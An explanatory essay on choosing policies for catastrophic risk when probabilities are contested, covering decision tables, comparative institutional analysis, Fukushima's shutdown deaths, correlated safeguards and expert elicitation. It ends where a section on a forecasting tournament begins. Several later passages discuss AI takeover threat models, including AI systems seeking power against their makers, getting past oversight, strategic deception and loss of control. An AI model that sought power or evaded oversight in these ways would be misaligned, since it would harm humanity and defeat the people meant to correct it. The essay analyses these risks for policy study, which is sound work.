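# Choosing among flawed responses to catastrophic risk when the probabilities are poorly known

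## Why the choice is hard when every option is flawed and the odds are unknown

Governments have to choose how to respond to possible large-scale disasters when they build flood defences, prepare for pandemics, limit greenhouse gases, license nuclear plants and, more recently, consider how to regulate advanced artificial intelligence. In ordinary policy analysis, an official lists the policies, assigns a probability to each outcome and recommends the policy that does best on average. This method is difficult to use for catastrophic risks because there are no agreed probabilities for the worst outcomes, and because every policy, including doing nothing, could end badly. Economists and philosophers have studied such choices in decision theory. Engineers and policy analysts have developed their own methods, largely unnoticed by decision theorists, as Helgeson (2018) noted in *Structuring Decisions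 Under Deep Uncertainty*.

### Risk and uncertainty

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. A gambler can work out the chance of a six from the shape of the die. An insurer cannot work out a building's chance of burning down that way, but can estimate it from records of thousands of buildings. Knight also borrowed the example of champagne makers, who know that a steady share of their bottles will burst, so they treat the breakage as a cost of production and pass it on to the customer.

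All of that is risk, but a manufacturer deciding whether to spend a large sum on a bigger factory is in a different position. He can do some calculations, but his situation is so unusual that he has no similar cases to count. He ends up with an opinion about how things will go and a sense of how far to trust it.

Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp, because almost nothing is entirely without precedent. He also weakened his own distinction by conceding that, when only a single decision is at issue, a person turns an opinion into odds and acts on them as on any others. Orthodox decision theorists build this into their theory by assuming, in Helgeson's account, that a decision-maker's beliefs are detailed enough to determine a single probability for every possibility.

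The concession helps less with catastrophes than with factories. A champagne maker who has the wrong breakage rate finds out by the end of the season. Two honest, well-read ministers may put the chance of a disaster at 1% and 20%, and no record of past outcomes will settle the disagreement before they have to act. If the disaster happens, there may be no later seasons over which to average out the loss. Knight recognized this too, arguing that sensible people hardly ever treat a decision in isolation except when it puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake.

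### Deep uncertainty

People may be unsure of more than the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, gave the standard definition of deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current guide to the institute's methods, has almost the same wording. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, by the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), uses it to mean that analysts cannot quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence.

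Climate change involves deep uncertainty about physical effects, economic damage and values. Farber reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, calls the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet deeply uncertain if warming passes 3°C. Economists use such different methods to estimate the damage at a given temperature that the panel could not identify a reliable range. People also disagree about how heavily to weigh harm to those who will live centuries from now against costs today, a disagreement that better ice measurements would not resolve.

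Because the definition includes the words "cannot agree", a decision is still deeply uncertain when a forecaster is quite sure of her figures but the people whose consent she needs are equally sure of different ones.

Under these conditions, the usual practice of having experts predict and officials act on the prediction becomes hazardous. Lempert and colleagues warned that a policy tuned closely to a best guess may fail if that guess is wrong. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, added that relying on prediction can also undermine trust. RAND's researchers promote an alternative method, which is a reason to discount their criticism somewhat. Prediction also works well for insurers when the record is long, as with house fires, but the record for catastrophes is usually short.

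### Catastrophes and their thin records

Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines catastrophe at several scales. A "catastrophic incident" is a disaster that brings extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption to an area. "Global catastrophic risk" is the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation across the world, and "existential risk" is the potential for human extinction. The law's examples of global threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies.

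A short record gives only a rough estimate of how likely a rare event is. Suppose an event happens with probability p in any year, independently of other years, and an analyst estimates p as the share of the past T years in which it happened. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically misses, is the square root of p(1 − p)/T. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on economists' envy of physics, considers an event that comes once in 50 years, so that p is 2%. With 50 years of records, the standard error is also about 2 percentage points, as large as p itself. Reducing it to 0.2 percentage points would take about 4,900 years of records.

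A record with no catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, about one century in twenty will pass without it. A hundred years without the event therefore do not rule out an annual chance of nearly 3%, by the 95% standard statisticians commonly use.

Influenza is one of the better documented dangers, yet the figures for its most lethal outbreaks come more from models than from recorded deaths. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected pandemic losses, draws on six global outbreaks since the 1700s. They killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population beyond normal mortality, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. For worse pandemics, the researchers had to fit their curve to the output of models. One modelling exercise, for the insurance industry, put the annual chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at between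 0.5% and 1%, a twofold range despite three centuries of history.

*WARNING* treats the difficulty of predicting rare events as a limit of purely statistical methods, which a good theory can overcome. Astronomers, for example, predict solar eclipses to the minute, though any one town rarely sees one. Theory and physical evidence also help with some natural catastrophes. Geologists date impact craters and use the spread of their sizes to estimate how often asteroids strike. Disasters that would arise from new technologies or new social conditions have neither a record nor a theory of that quality. Farber gives runaway AI as an example of an unprecedented disaster.

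Even a long geological record has a peculiarity, which is that nobody could find in it a catastrophe that ended all life. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that people who rely on observed frequencies will systematically underestimate catastrophes of the sort that leave no observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this with a toy model. Before each generation a supervolcano erupts with unknown chance p, and life survives any eruption with known chance s. After n generations a survivor looks back and counts k eruptions. For a given p, the probability of such a history is proportional to

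pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × sᵏ

The last factor, which represents the luck of having survived, does not contain p, so it does not affect the estimate. The history is most probable when p equals k/n, the observed frequency. Thomas accepts that, given long survival, the true rate is probably higher than the record suggests, but he argues that this effect is cancelled because long survival is also evidence of a low rate. His argument assumes that a survivor can reason like an outside observer, such as a Martian whose existence never depended on the eruptions. If that assumption is sound, we can use the records of asteroids and supervolcanoes without adjustment, though it does not help with dangers that have no record.

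When scientists calculate a probability instead of counting past events, they can also get the calculation wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out that a calculated chance of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound, including its theory, model and arithmetic. The full probability is the calculated chance times the probability that the argument is sound, plus the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed times the probability that it is flawed. As a made-up example, suppose physicists calculate a chance of one in a billion, one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The paper used the safety estimates for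 the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as its test case.

### Options, scenarios and expected loss

An option is a policy that a decision-maker could actually adopt, including carrying on as now. A scenario is one way the world could turn out, described well enough to say how each option would fare. The description can be very coarse. Helgeson recounts a stylised study of Boston's reservoirs with two scenarios, "too dry" and "wet enough". A climate is "too dry" if the existing system would fall short of demand more than one year in twenty.

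Decision theorists compare options across scenarios in a table. The invented example below concerns a hazardous activity that a government could leave alone, limit partly or limit strictly. Each loss combines the harm from the hazard with the cost of the policy, on an arbitrary scale where lower is better.

| Option | Mild scenario | Severe scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 40 | 100 |
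| Partial limits | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Strict limits | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| *Probability* | *90% − q* | *10%* | *q* |

No option is safe. Strict limits reduce the loss in the extreme scenario, but only to 45, and if the hazard turns out to be mild, the government has spent 30 unnecessarily. Each option is also the best in one scenario: carrying on in the mild one, partial limits in the severe one, and strict limits in the extreme one. The government therefore cannot rule out any option from the table alone and has to weigh the scenarios against each other.

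The usual way of doing so is by expected loss, the average loss of an option with each scenario's loss weighted by its probability. Actuaries set insurance premiums with calculations of this kind. In the example the government has good grounds for putting the severe scenario at 10%, but nobody knows the probability of the extreme scenario, q. The mild scenario gets whatever is left. The expected losses are:

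- Carry on: 0 × (0.9 − q) + 40 × 0.1 + 100 × q = 4 + 100q
- Partial limits: 10 × (0.9 − q) + 20 × 0.1 + 70 × q = 11 + 60q
- Strict limits: 30 × (0.9 − q) + 35 × 0.1 + 45 × q = 30.5 + 15q

If q is 5%, these come to 9, 14 and 31.25, so the government should carry on. At 25% they are 29, 26 and 34.25, so partial limits are best. At 50% they are 54, 41 and 38, so strict limits are best. The best option changes at break-even probabilities between these values. The two ministers, who estimate q at 1% and 20%, are on opposite sides of one of them, so they would recommend different policies even though they agree on every loss in the table.

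Expected loss is an odd measure for a decision that a country makes once. With q at 5%, carrying on has an expected loss of 9, but the government will actually lose 0, 40 or 100. A champagne maker, by contrast, loses close to the average every year, so the average is a good guide for him.

The example is also simpler than most real cases because only q is in doubt. In a real dispute, the parties may also disagree about the losses, the list of scenarios, or how to combine lives and money on a single scale. Broad scenarios also group different outcomes together: "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to empty reservoirs, all represented by a single figure.

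Officials have had little help with these problems. In 2003 the White House budget office told federal agencies that they could present a range of plausible scenarios when they were unable to assess likelihoods. Farber complained that the office gave no guidance on how to build the scenarios and did not alert agencies to more rigorous techniques for analysing them. Helgeson's division of a decision into structuring and choosing gives a better idea of where to begin, because officials must build a decision table before they can apply a rule to it.

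The decision-maker first lists the options that are actually available and compares them. They then try to put rough probabilities on the worst scenarios, choose a decision rule, and check whether one extreme scenario determines the answer. Next they test the leading options against many possible futures, including some that the first comparison left out, and decide what to do now and what to leave until they know more. Finally, they write contingency plans, each with the observable condition that would trigger it. In practice people go back and forth between these steps, and they often design a new option when one fails its tests.

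## Listing the real options and comparing them with each other

In the invented table of losses, the government still loses 45 under strict limits if the hazard turns out to be extreme. It loses 70 and 100 under the other two options in the same scenario, so an opponent who correctly quotes the 45 to argue that strict limits do not work has given no reason to switch to either of them. A flaw counts against a policy only if the government could adopt another policy that would do better, even with that policy's own flaws included.

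### Real alternatives and ideal ones

In a 1969 essay, *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz complained that economists often compared an existing arrangement with an ideal, found a discrepancy and declared the existing arrangement inefficient. He called this the nirvana approach, and later writers called it the nirvana fallacy. Demsetz wanted analysts to compare arrangements that could really exist. They could still use an ideal as a standard, as long as they judged all the practical alternatives against it. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the essay's central passage.

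He thought the nirvana approach made people prone to three fallacies. In the "grass is greener" fallacy, someone shows that one institution performs badly and assumes that another would perform better. For example, a critic might list a national health agency's mistakes in a pandemic and propose an international agency without asking what mistakes that agency would make. In the fallacy of the free lunch, someone treats a remedy as if it cost nothing, for example by proposing a vaccine stockpile without saying what the health service will give up to pay for it. In the "people could be different" fallacy, someone treats ordinary human behaviour as a defect that a better system would remove, for example by proposing a quarantine plan that works only if everybody stays at home for three months.

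The legal scholar Neil Komesar applied similar reasoning to the courts. Komesar (1981), in *In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis*, argued that we can best explain legal decisions by picturing judges as choosing the least imperfect institution for a given goal. He criticised economists for confusing imperfection with failure. In his view, all human institutions are substantially imperfect, so a judge learns little from the market's poor handling of a problem unless she also knows how a legislature or a court would handle it.

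Komesar's later dispute with the legal scholar Richard Epstein, recounted in Cole's *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), shows how the comparison can change a recommendation. Epstein wanted American courts to compensate many more landowners for losses from regulation. Komesar saw much to be said for the idea, but pointed out that courts could resolve only a small fraction of the resulting claims, and that a judiciary big enough to resolve them all would no longer have the same character. He concluded that most landowners might be better off putting up with the legislature's mistakes. Cole argues that reformers should compare the expected costs of a remedy with the observed costs of the failure they want to cure. Otherwise they keep turning to government when markets fail, then back to markets when government fails. Cole also quotes the economist Ronald Coase, who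 wrote that we choose between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

### Second best

Moving towards the ideal one step at a time is not always safe. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one of the conditions for an ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions is generally no longer the best course.

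A polluting monopoly is a common illustration. Suppose a single company makes a product at a cost of 20 per unit, and the pollution from each unit does harm worth 50. To sell Q units, the company must set a price of 100 − Q. The net benefit to society is what the product is worth to buyers, minus the costs of production and pollution, which comes to 30Q − Q²/2. The ideal has two parts: competition between sellers, and a pollution tax of 50 per unit. (The tax only moves money from the company to the government, so it is not itself a loss.)

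| Policy | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | 400 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | −800 |
| Monopoly with tax | 15 | 337.5 |
| Competition with tax | 30 | 450 |

A polluting monopolist keeps output low to keep the price high, which also limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly without taxing the pollution doubles output and makes society much worse off. Taxing the pollution without breaking up the monopoly also makes matters worse, because output was already near the right level. Society gains only if the government does both. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that being closer to the ideal is not evidence of being better, though they did not show that partial reforms usually do harm. A government therefore has to compare whole packages, including the parts it cannot change.

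### Describing each option as it would really work

The list should include continuing the current policy, and the analyst has to describe what would happen under it as fully as under any reform. A town that leaves its flood wall alone faces a growing risk as the wall ages and people build more houses behind it.

The analyst must also decide how much activity one option covers. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises this problem for artificial intelligence in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She considers a rule that forbids policies with a large enough chance of very serious harm. A regulator who applies the rule to one new AI system at a time may approve every one, since each adds very little danger and offers real benefits, while the same rule applied to the whole series might forbid it. If each of a hundred approvals carries an independent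 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. "Approve this system" and "approve systems like this one as they come" are therefore different options, and a government is usually adopting the second.

Reforms should be assessed just as realistically. As Conversable Economist points out, legislators with their own interests will amend a proposal, and officials with their own interests will carry it out. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. A strict treaty would cut that to 2% if states obeyed it, but there is only a 50% chance that they will. A weaker treaty would cut it to 5%, and there is a 90% chance that states will obey. If a treaty that states ignore does nothing, the chance of disaster is 6% under the strict treaty and 5.5% under the weaker one, so the weaker treaty is slightly better.

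A response can also create new risks. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguished the target risk, which a policy is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the policy increases. They sorted countervailing risks by who bears them and by whether the harm is of the same kind as the target risk. This table uses their names, with examples added for illustration.

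| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset: a flood wall keeps out the river but traps rainwater behind it | Risk transfer: the wall sends the river into the next town |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution: frail patients escape radiation but die from the strain of evacuation | Risk transformation: reactors close, and people elsewhere cannot afford heating |

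Countervailing risks are easy to miss when they fall on people other than those a policy is meant to protect, because those people may have no part in the decision and may never learn why they came to harm. Graham and Wiener urged governments that find a countervailing risk to look for "risk-superior" options, which reduce both that risk and the original one, rather than automatically decide not to act.

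### Deaths after Japan shut its reactors

Before March 2011, Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power. A tsunami then caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and by May 2012 the country had taken every reactor off the grid. Power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil instead, and charged more for electricity.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how many people died because of the higher prices by comparing Japan's electricity regions. Hokkaido had relied on nuclear power for 44% of its electricity, and its household prices rose by 33% between January 2011 and December 2014. In Chugoku, where the nuclear share had been 3%, prices rose by 15%. The government regulated household prices, and companies had to justify increases by their costs, so they could treat the increases as independent of how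 much electricity people wanted.

They used monthly records from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014. When the price of electricity rose 10%, households used about 3% less, with a delay of up to two months. A day below 0°C raised the death rate by about 0.7% compared with a day between 15°C and 19°C. Most of the extra deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, and cold is especially dangerous for old people. Days below freezing killed more people when electricity cost more, but they found no significant effect of price at other temperatures. This pattern supports their explanation, because saving on heating is mainly dangerous when it is very cold.

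In the 21 cities, cold killed an average of 1,683 people a year from 2011 to 2014. The researchers attributed 320 of those deaths a year to the price increases, or 1,280 over the four years. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, and if the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total exceeds 4,500. The researchers also cited a projection that radiation from the accident would eventually kill 130 people, and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. They concluded that the shutdown had done more harm than good.

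The estimate of deaths is careful, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Closing the other reactors could only reduce the chance of another accident, so the deaths it caused should be compared with those a second accident might have caused. On the researchers' figures, a repeat of Fukushima would kill about 1,360 people, fewer than the 4,500 who died because of higher electricity prices. Even if the shutdown had been certain to prevent one such repeat during those four years, it would have caused more deaths than it prevented. For an accident ten times as deadly, the shutdown would have broken even if it had averted a 33% chance of one over the four years, and for an accident a hundred times as deadly, about a 3.3% chance. Someone who thinks a much worse accident was a real possibility can therefore accept every number in the study and still defend the shutdown. This calculation counts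 only deaths from radiation, evacuation and cold. It leaves out the homes that people lost around the plant, which would strengthen the case for the shutdown, and the air pollution from the extra coal and oil, which would weaken it. A 2022 revision, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the 1,280 deaths, but its abstract no longer compares them with the accident's toll.

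Higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use that helped Japan cope without its reactors, according to *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023). The government also ran campaigns to save electricity, with regional targets of up to 15%, and asked households to use fans or set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. He and Tanaka compared regions with higher and lower targets and found that the campaigns made extreme temperatures deadlier, especially in summer. They estimated the toll at nearly 7,710 deaths a year, roughly seven times the annual figure that the price study implies for the whole country. Adding the two totals could count some deaths twice, because regions that had relied on nuclear power tended to have both steep price rises and high targets.

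Both numbers depend on how the reactors were closed. The deaths came from a closure in which old people paid more for heating and followed official advice to use less cooling. A government could have closed the same reactors while subsidising winter bills and telling the elderly to ignore that advice. That would have been a different option, and nobody can tell from these studies how many of the deaths it would have prevented.

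### Several safeguards at once

Governments rarely rely on a single measure, and the usual argument for combining several is that one may work where another fails. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

Independence does a lot of work in that sum. Suppose instead that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all three. That cause strikes 1% of the time. The rest of the time, each safeguard fails independently with a probability of about 9.1%, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is now

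0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1%

which is about eleven times the earlier figure, though no single safeguard has become less reliable. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce the total to about 1.0%. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would reduce it to about 0.6%, so it is often better to make the existing safeguards more different from each other than to add another one. Fukushima had several sources of power for cooling its reactors, but the earthquake cut the connection to the grid and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

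*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses layers of this kind to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity. It describes four ways people might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might not lead them to destroy us, which the paper calls alignment. If their goals would lead them to destroy us, people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous systems, which it calls oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the paper multiplies the four chances of failure. Someone who gives each layer a 90% chance of success gets a 0.01% chance of destruction. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 10% each it is about 66%.

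The multiplication is valid even if the layers share causes of failure, because each figure is the chance that a layer fails *given that the earlier ones have failed*. Such figures are hard to supply. In the example with a common cause, the first safeguard fails 10% of the time, the second fails 18% of the time once the first has failed, and the third fails 59% of the time once both have failed. Anyone who relied on the third safeguard's own record would use 10% instead of 59%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that conflict between humans and AI systems would make both alignment and oversight harder. A reader who began with a 50% chance of success for every layer might therefore lower the chance for oversight to 20% in a world where alignment has already failed, which would raise the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 10%.

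Vredenburgh objects that the model suits sudden disasters better than gradual ones. She draws a comparison with financial crises, in which banks become more fragile together over many years until a shock exposes the weakness, and no single powerful bank is the cause. If societies come to depend on AI in the same way, a halt in technical progress need not make them safe, because existing systems could go on weakening institutions. Cappelen and colleagues reply in print that their definition already covers this case, since AI that can destroy humanity slowly is powerful enough to count, and the first layer has therefore failed. This keeps the arithmetic valid but makes the first layer harder to satisfy. Someone who gave it a high probability because she expected progress to stall would now have to ask whether it will stall early enough.

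They conceded more to another philosopher, Leonard Dung, who noted that they had left out some ways of surviving, such as well-behaved AI systems restraining dangerous ones. They agreed that in principle their method gives an upper limit on the risk, though they doubt that it overestimates by much. The method gives an upper limit only if the conditional probabilities are right, and someone who overlooks shared causes will set them too low.

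One safeguard can also undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, governments see no need to ban more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of these gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. As with the polluting monopoly, an improvement in one part makes the whole worse. They are guessing that the city's destruction would have led to a lasting ban, and they concede that past accidents have not held back a technology for anything like a thousand years. They recommend being ready to press for a ban after an accident, not causing an accident. Vredenburgh adds that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the victims as a mere means.

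### Biases in the comparison

People do not always compare options evenly, even when they have the full list. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. Participants stated the highest vaccine risk at which they would still vaccinate a child. Anyone who cared only about the child's chance of survival would accept up to 9 deaths in 10,000, but many refused at that level, and the most they would accept was about 5 on average. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm that comes from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm that comes from acting. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) disputed the finding. They criticised how such experiments measured acceptable risk, and when they changed the procedure they found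 no general bias against vaccination. Many philosophers also think that causing a death really is worse than failing to prevent one. That view is harder to apply to a government, which is as responsible for deciding to continue a policy as for deciding to change it.

Zero-risk bias can favour drastic action instead. Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther (1993) described two waste sites, one causing 8 cases of cancer a year and the other 4. Two clean-up plans would each prevent 6 cases across both sites. A third would prevent only 5 but make the second site completely safe, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others. Closing every reactor has a similar appeal because it eliminates one well-known danger. The deaths that follow are hard to see because, as Neidell and colleagues observe, nobody can attribute any particular death to the price of electricity.

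In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for one such distortion, an unreasoned preference for the way things are. It applies when a policy would change some quantity, such as the height of a flood wall. If people think raising the wall would be bad, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they reject both, they are claiming that the present height is about the best possible, and they ought to explain why. Perhaps engineers calculated it carefully. But if the height only reflects what the town could afford in 1950, the objectors may just be attached to what they have.

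They may also have good reason to answer that change itself is disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a second version, the double reversal test. Writing about the enhancement of human intelligence, they imagined a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and most people would accept it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to reduce people's intelligence to its old level. If the higher level is worth keeping, and the therapy was worth the disruption and risk when the poison was there, we have a reason to think it would have been worthwhile without any poison. The test is of little use for policies that do not move a quantity up or down. It also only shifts the burden of argument, which people can meet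 by explaining why the present level is a good one.

### Who writes the list

Which option is "least bad" depends on the list, so an official can make almost any policy look least bad by comparing it only with worse ones. Demsetz himself may have done something like this in 1967, two years before his essay on the nirvana approach, when he argued that private ownership of land is better than common ownership. Cole complains that Demsetz dwelt on the cost of getting a community to agree on rules for shared land but did not try to estimate the cost of dividing it into private plots. Cole thinks a fairer comparison would have included common ownership under improved rules. Debates about nuclear power after Fukushima can go wrong in the same way if the only choices considered are running every reactor or closing them all. The Japanese government first closed the reactors in the areas most at risk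 from earthquakes, so a partial shutdown was available for at least some months.

This is a good reason to distrust a short list from someone who already favours one of the items on it. It is not a reason to go back to judging policies against an ideal, since a missing option can be added to the list. Komesar wrote that criticism is useful only if it offers an available alternative or at least shows an understanding of what is currently possible. Taken strictly, that would rule out criticism from an engineer who finds a crack in a dam but doesn't know how to repair it, even though her discovery should start the search for new options. A better rule is that a critic may point out a flaw without having an alternative, but cannot conclude from the flaw alone that the policy should be dropped.

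People who defend a policy as the least bad, as supporters of rival plans for superintelligent AI now do, should say why they left other options out. Some options are physically impossible or would take too long. Others are called "politically impossible", which often means unlikely, and the defender should then give a rough chance of adoption, as in the example of the two treaties, instead of quietly setting it at zero. This excuse is weakest when the defender is the obstacle, as when a minister calls a tax unavailable only because he refuses to propose it. Even a list that leaves out nothing feasible may still be short because of earlier failures. A government that neglected its flood walls for twenty years may be right that evacuation is now the least bad option and still deserve blame for having no better one.

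Longer lists take more time to draw up, and they also make the top-ranked option more likely to disappoint. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, explains why. Every estimate of an option's value contains some error, and the option that ranks first is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. The effect also grows with the size of the errors, which are usually largest for a new proposal that nobody has yet tried or criticised. The analyst should include such a proposal but mark down its promised benefits until critics have had time to look for its flaws.

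## Putting rough probabilities on the worst cases

A government that has listed its options and estimated their losses still has no figure for q, the probability of the extreme scenario. Even if it declines to name one, whatever it does next will make sense for only some values of q. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public discusses AI risk, argues that people who have to choose must work with rough, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. The engineers who warned NASA not to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

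### Events that have never happened

Even when a disaster has never been recorded, milder versions of it often have. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this to predict misbehaviour that testers have never seen. Companies test a language model on far fewer prompts than the public will later send it. The researchers measured how likely the model was to misbehave on each test prompt, even when the probability was tiny, and extrapolated from how quickly that probability rose among the riskiest prompts. When they forecast how often the public's prompts would cross a danger threshold that almost no test prompt had crossed, their errors were about a quarter as large, on a logarithmic scale, as those from a standard log-normal curve.

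This kind of extrapolation assumes that the worst cases have the same causes as the mild ones. For example, a record of small floods is a fair guide to larger floods unless they are caused by a dam breaking.

When even mild cases are scarce, people can ask narrower questions. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* describes the views of James Acton, an expert on nuclear weapons, who compares forecasting nuclear war to forecasting a modern American presidential election using only the results from before 1804. He still thinks such forecasting is worthwhile, and suggests conditional questions, such as how much more likely nuclear use would become if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

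Policymakers need conditional forecasts but can easily misread them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election, which may be true only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win. Similarly, forecasters might say that disaster is more likely if governments impose strict limits, only because governments tend to impose them when the danger already looks serious. Anyone filling in a table of options needs to estimate what the limits themselves would change, with everything else held the same.

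### Asking experts systematically

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask a group of experts in a room, but the most senior or most confident person may sway the others. In the Delphi method, as *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes it, experts first read the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasoning behind unusual answers, and the experts revise their estimates over further rounds until they converge. American nuclear regulators relied on expert panels in NUREG-1150, their assessment of severe accidents at five power plants, because too few such accidents had happened to calculate probabilities from past cases.

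A newer version, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), no longer aims to make experts' estimates converge. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this protocol. Experts discuss the points where their first estimates differ most, and may then keep their original figures. This is better suited to deep uncertainty, because a panel pressed to agree may hide a disagreement that the government needs to know about.

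The protocol also asks experts for four numbers for each quantity. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave these numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. People asked for a 90% interval usually make it too narrow. Letting them set the limits first and then state their confidence reduces this overconfidence. The nine experts still aren't a representative sample, and the researchers describe them as a convenience sample.

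*Scalable Delphi* proposes using language models as panelists, which would make the process cheap enough to repeat whenever a threat changes. AI systems are now good at ordinary forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin so small it could easily have been chance. However, a larger team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten. Models trained on the same text may also make the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them to a panel would help little.

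### Splitting an event into steps

Experts often find it easier to estimate the steps that lead to a disaster than the disaster itself. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. Hadshar, in a summary of AI forecasts, sets out his first four steps, each with its probability given the steps before:

- By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically at an advanced level: 65%.
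- There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would do so but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of the systems in use do seek power in ways with a very large impact, such as over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 13.5%. Splitting the event into steps lets people see where they disagree and update one step without starting again. A reader persuaded by recent progress to raise the first step's probability to 95% would get about 20%.

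The product looks more precise than it is. If every step is 10 percentage points too high, the answer should be about 6%, and if every step is 10 points too low, it should be about 25%. If errors of this size are plausible, Carlsmith would do better to report that range than 13.5%. Adding steps can also lower the answer without good reason. An analyst who divides an event into ten steps and gives each what feels like a generous 80% ends up at 11%. She may have forgotten that the eighth step is probably more likely once the first seven have happened than it looks from today. She may also have left out other routes to the same disaster.

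Some researchers decline to give a probability. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 experimental studies on how well they measured dangerous traits such as strategic deception, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this rating describes the quality of the evidence from systems available up to mid-2025, and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. A government can use such a grade to decide which experiments to fund, but cannot multiply it by a loss to get an expected loss. An official who has to choose between options will therefore end up turning it into a rough probability, possibly without noticing.

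### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to collect probability estimates for global disaster ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, recruited 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The rest were "superforecasters", who had predicted events up to two years ahead with unusual accuracy. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, earning money if they succeeded.

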